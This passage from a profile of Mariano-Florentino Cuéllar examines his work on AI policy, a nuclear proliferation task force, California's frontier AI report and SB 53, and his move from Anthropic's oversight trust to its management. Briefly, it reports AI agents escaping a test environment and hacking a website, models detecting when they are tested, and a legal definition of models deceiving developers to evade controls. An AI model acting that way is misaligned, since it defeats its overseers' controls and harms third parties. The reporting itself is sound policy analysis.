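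The history is right but may not be a good guide. More demand creates more jobs only if people do most of the extra work. Programmers are still needed when programming languages improve, but they may not be if an AI system can write and test a whole program. The authors expected AI progress to continue or speed up, but chose not to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most things people can. That let them concentrate on practical uses, but it left out the case in which their job forecasts are most likely to fail.

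They were also more optimistic than Winter-Levy and Leicht about poorer countries. Schmidt told them that rich countries fear AI will displace experts, while poor countries don't have enough experts. A tool that helped nurses diagnose patients could help a great deal where there are few doctors. Both views can be right, since a country may gain from AI and still fall further behind the countries that own it.

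On regulation, the paper closely follows Cuéllar's earlier scholarship. He was the only lawyer among its nine authors, so he was probably responsible for much of this part. The authors wanted governments to apply existing law first, including injury law, fraud law and the rules on medical devices. They wrote that even if this handled 80% to 90% of the problems, society would need new policies for the rest. The percentage is an assumption, not a measurement. The gaps they named were serious ones:

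- Models that help to run power grids or air traffic control need credible testing and backups.
- Governments need ways to find out whether the most advanced models help people carry out cyberattacks or design specialised weapons.
- Auditors need clear criteria, because many existing proposals for AI audits don't specify the tests or who is qualified to run them.

They also proposed 18 "milestones" for researchers. One was a deepfake detector that international organisations would keep to themselves. If the detector were public, forgers could run their fakes through it and adjust them until they passed.

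Cuéllar and colleagues cited the Carnegie group's work and took a middle position on open-weight models. They wanted rules that kept as many benefits of openness as possible while making the models harder to misuse. This doesn't settle the difficult case of a dangerous model that can't be controlled once it is released openly.

Several people with ties to Google wrote the paper, so it was unlikely to call for heavy regulation of the company. But its preference for existing law plus narrow additions matches what Cuéllar had written as a judge, so his co-authors need not have persuaded him. He was already working on the same questions for Governor Gavin Newsom as a leader of the California working group.

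### The nuclear task force

The Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security is the fullest example from these years of Cuéllar leading a bipartisan group. Carnegie set it up in October 2024 with Harvard's Belfer Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and biological weapons. Cuéllar co-chaired it with Ernest Moniz, Obama's energy secretary, and Meghan O'Sullivan, who advised George W. Bush on Iraq and Afghanistan.

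The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Bipartisan Task Force Calls for Revitalized U.S. Strategy to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* lists the members' posts but not their parties. The table sorts all 16 people, including the chairs, by the side on which they held elected or political office.

| Background | People |
|---|---|
| Democratic | Cuéllar; Moniz; Rose Gottemoeller, arms control negotiator and later NATO's deputy head; Jessica Mathews, former Carnegie president; Sam Nunn, former senator; Daniel Poneman, former deputy energy secretary; Susan Rice, former national security adviser; Wendy Sherman, former deputy secretary of state |
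| Republican | O'Sullivan; Bob Corker, former senator; Stephen Hadley, former national security adviser; Kori Schake, of the American Enterprise Institute |
| Mainly military, intelligence or academic | Matthew Bunn, Harvard; Francis Gavin, Johns Hopkins; Michael Morell, former acting CIA director; Sandy Winnefeld, retired admiral |

The group was bipartisan, but Democrats outnumbered Republicans two to one. Its Republicans also belonged to the party's older foreign policy establishment, which generally values alliances and treaties more than Donald Trump does. Corker had quarrelled publicly with Trump while still a senator. The group's members could agree with one another more easily than they could have agreed with the administration.

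The task force met four times, the last in July 2025. Members first discussed the risks, then the American interests at stake, and only then compared four broad policies, ranging from tolerating some new nuclear states to strict efforts to prevent any. They borrowed this sequence from the Gilpatric Committee, which President Lyndon Johnson set up after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Four staff members drafted most of the report.

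Their Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security published *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* in September 2025. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has joined them in the past 25 years. The task force thought it plausible that three to five more would seek nuclear weapons in the next decade. Apart from Iran, the most likely candidates were American allies and partners that had begun to doubt the U.S. promise to defend them. Leaders in Poland, Germany, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had all talked openly about nuclear weapons or other ways to protect themselves.

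The task force concluded unanimously that the United States should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any country, "friend or foe". It debated and rejected the view, held by some American analysts, that it would be fine for a few more allies to have nuclear weapons because they would then need less American protection. An ally's government can change, and its weapons could draw the United States into a nuclear war. Making one exception would also make it much harder to refuse others. And if South Korea raced to build a bomb, North Korea or China might attack before it finished.

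They recommended five lines of policy:

1. Renew the promise to defend allies, with the allies paying for stronger conventional forces of their own.
2. Look for limited cooperation with China and Russia, which also have reasons to keep the number of nuclear states small.
3. Keep the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries give up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.
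4. Rebuild American exports of nuclear power plants, because suppliers can set conditions and Russia now dominates the market.
5. Pay for the experts, intelligence and military strength that the other four require.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the task force's last meeting. Its members accepted that the strikes had set Iran back but thought that force would rarely, if ever, bring lasting success. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have ended Syria's nuclear programme, while its attack on Iraq in the 1980s pushed Saddam Hussein to pursue nuclear weapons harder and more secretly.

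The report has no section of dissents, but members endorsed only its "general policy thrust", not necessarily every finding and recommendation. They could therefore sign without publicly objecting to proposals they disliked. This is normal for such groups and makes agreement easier to reach. The main weakness is in the first recommendation. The task force admitted that military planning can't make up for allies' doubts about American politics, and a task force can do little to ease those doubts.

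In their foreword, the three chairs supported the administration's aims of arms talks with Russia and China, a new agreement with Iran and a larger nuclear power industry. They quoted Vice President JD Vance saying that he and Trump hated nuclear proliferation. Then they criticised the administration for casting doubt on alliances and for cutting staff and budgets at the agencies that deal with proliferation. This was a careful, sensible way to disagree with people whose help they needed, though it's impossible to tell which chair was responsible for it.

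There is little sign that the task force changed policy quickly. It had urged the United States to keep its moratorium on explosive nuclear tests, but at the end of October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. His energy secretary then said the tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions. Carnegie later described the task force as the first high-level effort of its kind since 1964. That is generous, because a commission created by Congress examined the spread of nuclear and biological weapons in 2008.

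### Nuclear weapons and AI

Cuéllar worked on the control of AI and nuclear technology at the same time, but the documents he signed make only a limited comparison between the two. The Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security treated AI mainly as something that could help or hinder bomb-makers. AI can assist with the complex modelling that weapon design requires, which reduces the expertise a country needs. It can also help inspectors combine satellite images, trade records and other clues to find a secret programme. The members wanted governments, companies and scientists to work together so that AI helps inspectors more than it helps bomb-makers.

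Cuéllar and colleagues mentioned the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, mostly to show how AI development differed from it. The project cost about $2 billion, or $27 billion in today's money, and they thought investment in AI was roughly comparable. But the American government paid for the bomb, whereas private companies pay for AI and employ most of the people who understand it. They concluded that governments would have to work with industry. That is reasonable, though working with industry also leaves governments dependent on the companies they are supposed to check.

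### Advisory work for the Biden administration

Cuéllar's two federal advisory seats gave him some contact with national security officials while he ran Carnegie. As a member of the Foreign Affairs Policy Board, he gave the secretary of state outside advice. His OECD profile also lists him as a member of an OECD expert group on the future of AI.

Biden announced at the end of May 2024 that he would appoint Cuéllar to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, so Cuéllar could have served for at most about eight months before Trump took office. The board's members see classified material and advise the president privately, so the appointment is a sign of trust, but there is no public record of what Cuéllar contributed. Neither board gave him authority over policy, and neither appointment is evidence that he had worked with Trump's officials.

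### Departure and successor

On 15 January 2026 Carnegie announced that Cuéllar would leave that summer for his two Stanford posts, at the behavioural sciences centre and at the Knight-Hennessy Scholars, where he was to succeed Hennessy, his co-author on the 2024 paper. Social Science Space's *‘Tino’ Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study* (2026) called his appointment at the centre permanent because an interim director had run it since the previous summer. The announced plan did not include a move to Anthropic's management.

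Jane Hartley, a former ambassador who chaired Carnegie's board, led the search for Cuéllar's successor. On 11 June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) named Avril Haines as its eleventh president, to start on 28 September. Haines had been Biden's director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025, and before that deputy director of the CIA and Obama's principal deputy national security adviser. She is a lawyer, like Cuéllar, but has far more experience of national security. As intelligence director she oversaw the agencies that Cuéllar's advisory board reviewed, including the CIA under Burns.

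## The California report on frontier AI and SB 53, 2024 to 2025

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. The same day he announced that Cuéllar and two scientists, one from Stanford and one from Berkeley, would help the state find another approach. They published their report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the report, exactly a year after the veto. None of Cuéllar's other work on AI has affected a statute so directly, though many others contributed to it and legislators dropped some of what the group wanted.

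### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction or a very damaging cyberattack. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that it covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

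- test the models for dangerous abilities and follow a written safety plan;
- keep the ability to shut the models down promptly;
- have an outside auditor check their compliance every year;
- report safety incidents to the state.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and the attorney general could have sued those that didn't. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described this as a form of liability. It was the most contentious part of the bill. A court could have decided whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas a disclosure rule only requires the developer to make them public.

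The state Senate passed an early version by 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website sympathetic to the bill. Opposition grew over the summer. OpenAI and much of the technology industry lobbied against it, and eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Anthropic requested changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

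In his veto message, which The Hill quoted, Newsom argued that concentrating on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on evidence. R Street, a free-market think tank, later praised his reasoning but accused him of abandoning it when he issued new AI rules for state contractors in 2026.

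Newsom's point about size is only partly convincing. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason for a bill to cover them as well as large ones. His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it selects models by the computing power used to train them. His demand for evidence was more reasonable, and it gave the working group its task.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide, since California was home to 32 of the 50 AI companies on a Forbes list.

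### The working group

Cuéllar's fellow co-leads were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047 in a Fortune article that August, arguing that it would harm academic research, small companies and open-source software. She had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Supporters of the bill therefore had some reason to expect the report to be lenient towards the industry.

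Cuéllar was the only lawyer among the three. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie, and more than a dozen others helped write and edit the report, so outsiders can't tell which passages are Cuéllar's. His old colleague Daniel Ho, who had studied federal agencies' use of AI with him, was a senior adviser, and another, David Engstrom, reviewed the draft. The reviewers, who disagreed with one another about AI, included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe.

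The group published its draft on 18 March 2025, with an online form for comments, and received more than 60 responses. Universities, businesses and non-profit groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. It takes no position on any particular bill and does not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental impact of data centres.

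### Tobacco, oil and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues began with the "evidence dilemma," a term from an international report that Bengio led. Governments may write useless rules if they regulate AI before they understand the risks, but they may act too late if they wait for proof. Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting, and using that evidence in later laws.

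The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also took a broad view of what counts as evidence. Governments can use computer models, tests designed to make a system misbehave, and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. The report pointed out that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

The report's first historical case was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and by the time the internet became a commercial network they were very hard to remove. The report concluded that safety is easiest to build in early. It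 also called litigation "reactive and piecemeal", a less hopeful view of the courts than Cuéllar had taken in 2019.

The tobacco case is about companies that knew more than their customers. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed it, but they funded campaigns to make the science look uncertain. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. The industry had resisted anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Cuéllar knew the industry from his work on the 2009 tobacco law.

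Oil companies did something similar with climate research. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. The California report argued that independent assessment would have given governments this information decades earlier. Under the general approach, which the report called "trust but verify", the state relies on companies' expertise but has somebody else check their claims.

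Three shorter examples, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are meant to show that industries can do well under regulation. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them.

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparisons unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The authors replied that they weren't accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison doesn't depend on bad motives, only on a company knowing more about its product's risks than anyone else and making money by selling it. A more serious weakness is that all three main cases are about governments that acted too late or too weakly. The report doesn't examine any technology that early regulation held back, the outcome opponents of SB 1047 feared.

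### Disclosure, outside testing and incident reports

The report's case for disclosure relied partly on an index that Bommasani had helped create, which scored 14 AI developers on their openness in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about a model's risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for the model's effects in use. The report sought more information about where training data comes from, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use the models.

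The California report argued that companies could disclose much more without giving up trade secrets or helping attackers, because they already collect most of the information and their rivals know some of it. This argument is plausible for summaries of safety tests but harder to apply to specific security flaws. The report accepted that whoever can fix a flaw should hear about it before the public does.

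A company can disclose only what it knows, so the report called independent assessment "essential". Outside testers are more numerous and varied than a company's own, and they don't depend on the company for money. But many companies' terms of service prohibit testing that finds safety flaws, so a researcher who tries it risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report supported a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith research, similar to the protection that some computer security researchers have.

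The California Report on Frontier AI Policy identified a gap in whistleblower law, which mainly protects employees who report illegal acts. An AI company could break its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking the law, and an employee who reported this might have no protection. The report suggested that legislators consider covering such cases. It left open whether to protect contractors too, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

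The California Report on Frontier AI Policy modeled its proposed system for reporting incidents on those for aircraft, vaccines and computer security. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Officials would start with a short, clear list of harms, so that trivial reports didn't bury the important ones, and add to it as they learned. The report acknowledged that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, and that the system would need staff to read the submissions.

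### Which developers the rules should cover

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of test for deciding which companies a law covers:

| Basis of the test | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Generally a bad choice, because a small company can build a powerful model |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Useful as a first filter, but not alone |
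| The model's abilities | Results on a test of hacking skill | Promising, but experts don't agree on the tests |
| The model's impact | Number of users | Promising, but hard to measure, especially for open-weight models |

Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and there are accepted ways to measure it. But it is a poor guide to danger, and a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. The group wanted officials to be able to change both the threshold and the type of test.

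### From the draft to the final report

The final version made a stronger case that the risks were growing. Since March, Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The report also cited new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests may underestimate the danger.

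They made several other changes:

- They discussed how state rules fit with federal ones, and added examples to the historical cases.
- They acknowledged that forced disclosure might violate companies' right to free speech.
- They considered whistleblower protection for people who aren't employees.
- They put more emphasis on a narrow definition of incidents at first, and criticised tests based only on computing power more strongly.
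- They made clear that the proposed safe harbour was for researchers, not AI companies.

Commenters had also asked for a precise definition of a reportable incident and more detail on how to implement the proposals. The group mostly left both to legislators.

### What SB 53 adopted, narrowed and left out

Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January 2025, as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. On 9 July he added disclosure rules for the largest developers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented these rules as based on the working group's recommendations. The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

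The working group's influence is easy to see in the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The legislature's opening findings mention both the group and its report, and repeat some of the report's principles almost word for word. The main provisions compare as follows:

| Subject | Report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks and the measures against them | Adopted. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
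| Testing before release | Disclose results and how independent the testers were | Mostly adopted. Large developers must publish summaries with each new model |
| Training data and effects on society | Disclose more about both | Left out |
| Third-party assessment | Essential, with legal protection for researchers | Narrowed. Large developers must describe their use of outside assessors but needn't use any, and researchers get no protection |
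| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Narrowed. It covers such dangers, but only for some employees and no contractors |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, optional for users | Adopted. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Developers covered | Don't rely on computing power alone, and avoid general measures of company size | Partly rejected. The law uses computing power and revenue |
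| Updating the thresholds | Make both the numbers and the measures easy to change | Narrowed. A state agency recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them |
| Fines | No amount proposed | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million counts as large and has most of the duties. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but the $1 million fine applies only to large ones. The group had advised against measures of company size because they could miss a small company with a dangerous model. The legislature accepted that risk to spare start-ups, and said in its findings that it might need another law later. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it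 must consider the report's three practical considerations: whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally. This is one of the law's better provisions, because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears about it.

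Some of the gaps appeared late. At one stage the bill required annual audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee added them to carry out the group's advice on third-party assessment, but they aren't in the final law. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

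Even a $10 million fine would be small for a leading AI company, so the lower fine probably makes little difference. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, and companies probably have more to fear from a public lawsuit than from the fine itself.

The cuts to whistleblower protection matter more. SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported critics' complaints about this limit. "Illusion" is slightly too strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. But an engineer on another team who reports a danger that breaks no law doesn't get SB 53's protection,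 the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had identified.

### How each side reacted

Many of SB 1047's supporters accepted SB 53, a smaller law. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care, the power to shut models down and the audits, but it was the first American law written specifically for the safety of frontier models. Steptoe, a law firm, concluded that SB 53 reflected the group's work but was narrower than earlier proposals.

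Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the final major amendments. It said it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. The company had little to lose by endorsing the bill, because it already published a safety framework and test results for its models, and it stood to gain from a law that made less careful competitors do the same. Cuéllar had no post at Anthropic until he joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust four months later.

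OpenAI was more concerned about duplicate rules. In August 2025 it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had accepted similar federal or European ones. The final law goes a little way towards this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting system that is at least about as strict as California's, which companies can then use instead. The law also stops cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. This gives developers uniform rules within the state, which many of them want Congress to provide nationally.

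### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the law's first well-known test, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. But according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

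The state's answer follows from the definitions. Most kinds of critical safety incident require that a death, injury or catastrophe has occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody therefore usually doesn't qualify. SB 1047 would have included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener therefore has a good but not conclusive argument that the earlier bill would have covered the hack.

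The working group shares some responsibility, because it had recommended a narrow definition to begin with, and the legislature adopted that idea. But the group had also described how reporting systems in other fields collect near misses, which are valuable because nobody has been hurt yet, and the legislature mostly ignored this.

Cuéllar helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on how to carry out the law. Carnegie published it on 10 November, three months after he joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. According to a note, he did his part of the work at Carnegie. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California get more information about serious incidents, build up independent testing and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

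California has begun to address the lack of audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on third-party audits, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) explains that one creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither bill requires developers to be audited. On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to make recommendations on compulsory checks, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. By early December, lawmakers were proposing to place independent auditors inside the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

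It is too soon to say whether SB 53 has made AI safer. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, and companies' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. The law's influence on other states is clearer. New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

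### One federal rule or many state laws

The main argument for a single federal rule is that a company trains one frontier model and sells it across the country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone. Fifty different laws would also be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies.

Congress has not supplied a federal alternative. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the ban came with no federal safety standard. Bommasani and colleagues took a middle position, in which states would coordinate their rules and leave room for federal action that offered comparable protection. The tobacco case showed the danger of a weaker federal rule, because Congress's single-line warning had blocked stronger state action.

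In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't do so by itself. An agency needs authority from Congress to override a state law, and the task force has to persuade a judge.

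In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for that power. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That makes it stricter on audits than SB 53 and closer to what the working group recommended. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

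The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections have changed the prospects again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard with tougher oversight. By early December, Congress had not overridden SB 53, which has a clause saying that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

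## From Anthropic's oversight trust to its management, January to August 2026

### Two announcements in January

On 21 January, six days after the Carnegie Endowment announced that Cuéllar would return to Stanford, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust named him as a trustee. The role was part-time, so he could expect to combine it with his two Stanford posts. He was a trustee for a little over six months and ran the Stanford programmes for less than six weeks.

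Before he was chosen to direct CASBS, the behavioural sciences centre, he had chaired its board for five years and helped lead the search for an earlier director, Sarah Soule. According to Social Science Space, he wanted the centre to ask large questions across disciplines, such as how to make democracy more resilient. Abby Smith Rumsey, the board's chair, said he had "a clear vision" of how the social sciences would engage with technologies such as AI.

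The Trust wanted him for his knowledge of government and foreign affairs. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, said AI was becoming a factor in competition between countries and the Trust needed people who understood that. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his ability to work across law, government, academia and technology. Anthropic published both statements along with one from Cuéllar, who credited the company's leaders with "a genuine commitment to thinking deeply about the societal implications of their work". People usually say something kind when they accept an appointment, so his praise is weak evidence of how hard he meant to question those leaders, whom he was working for by August.

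### How the Trust works

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to deal with a problem in ordinary company law. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders first. But a powerful AI model could harm people who own no stock and have never dealt with the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may take those people into account, but they don't answer to them. The Trust is supposed to make most of the directors answer to people with no financial interest in the company.

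It does this mainly by choosing directors:

1. The existing trustees pick new trustees, in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic's own board picked the first five in 2023, after a year-long search. Under the 2023 design, trustees serve one-year terms.
2. The Trust holds a special class of stock, called Class T, with almost no economic value. It lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.
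3. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who runs the company.

The trustees also advise the board and management, particularly on the risks of AI and its effects on society. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said it didn't expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to concentrate on rarer questions, such as whether managers had enough reason to test a model for catastrophic risks when they could gain by releasing it first.

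Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. They hold no equity, take no share of the profits, and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The rule matters because Anthropic is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a tiny holding could be worth more than a trustee's other income.

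The Trust should have five members, but it had only three or four from January to late October 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Trustees | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Until 21 January | Shah, Richard Fontaine, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson | 4 |
| 21 January to 9 July | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 3 |
| 9 July to early August | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke | 4 |
| Early August to October | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 3 |
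| From late October | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | 4 |

Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Bahl runs Evidence Action, a development charity, and Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both had been trustees since 2023 and left on the day Cuéllar joined. For most of his time on the Trust, Cuéllar was one of three people choosing a majority of the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies.

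### Cuéllar's six months as a trustee

Two directors joined Anthropic's board while he was a trustee: Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, in February, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. The company hadn't said that the Trust chose Liddell, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked this out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* by eliminating the seats that other groups fill.

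By October, Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. The Trust doesn't have to make public filings, so outsiders can't tell how much Cuéllar influenced either appointment. The search for Liddell may well have begun before Cuéllar arrived.

The Trust soon lost its majority when Jay Kreps, a technology executive it had put on the board, resigned in late May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote, as loops pointed out. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but it was still empty in late October. Finding a director for a company of this size can take months, and the seat had been empty for little more than two months when Cuéllar left, but an understaffed Trust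 had still not fully used its main power, choosing directors.

### July at Stanford and the move on 4 August

Cuéllar took over at CASBS in July, becoming the fifth person to run the centre in about four years. Its longtime head, Margaret Levi, left in August 2022. An interim director followed her, then Soule, who left for Stanford's business school in June 2025, and then another interim director.

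Anthropic announced his new job on 4 August, and he left both Stanford programmes six days later. "This change comes as a surprise to all of us," Rumsey said in a statement quoted by Social Science Space. She mentioned his very short tenure but wished him well and called him a close friend of the centre. The centre and the university had to begin another search.

Cuéllar said he made the move because democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and nowhere was more consequential for that work than Anthropic. This reason is believable, given how long he had studied AI and government, but it doesn't explain why he accepted the job in August rather than before he took up two posts that other people had planned around.

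### A trustee who joined the company

Cuéllar helped oversee Anthropic while holding no financial stake in it, then took a paid job there. The move raises a question about how independent trustees can be, but no critic seems to have published an objection to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, mentioned it only as the reason for a vacancy.

A trustee may have to support directors who would delay a profitable model or dismiss a chief executive. A trustee who hopes to work for that chief executive has a reason not to support them. The ban on owning stock covers money a trustee could make while serving, but not a salary or shares the company might offer afterwards. Anthropic's announcement didn't give Cuéllar's pay. Senior jobs at technology companies usually come with shares, and investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

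None of this depends on Cuéllar having done anything improper. Future trustees and the managers they oversee now know that the company may hire a trustee.

The seriousness of the problem depends partly on when the job talks began, but Anthropic didn't say when that was or whether Cuéllar stayed out of the Trust's business during them. The Trust appointed Bernanke on 9 July, less than four weeks before the announcement. If Cuéllar was already discussing a job, he was helping to choose another overseer of his future employer. The surprise at Stanford is only weak evidence that the talks started late, because people often don't tell their current employer about such talks.

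Anthropic said that Cuéllar had stepped down from the Trust to join the company and that the Trust would select a successor under its normal process. Because he resigned, he would not be a trustee and an executive at the same time. Holding both roles would have defeated the Trust's purpose. His resignation does not remove the incentive that the prospect of a job at Anthropic creates for trustees.

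Other professions address that incentive with waiting periods. Under American law, an accounting firm generally can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for the firm within the past year. Cuéllar went straight from the Trust to Anthropic, so if the Trust had a waiting period, it didn't prevent the move.

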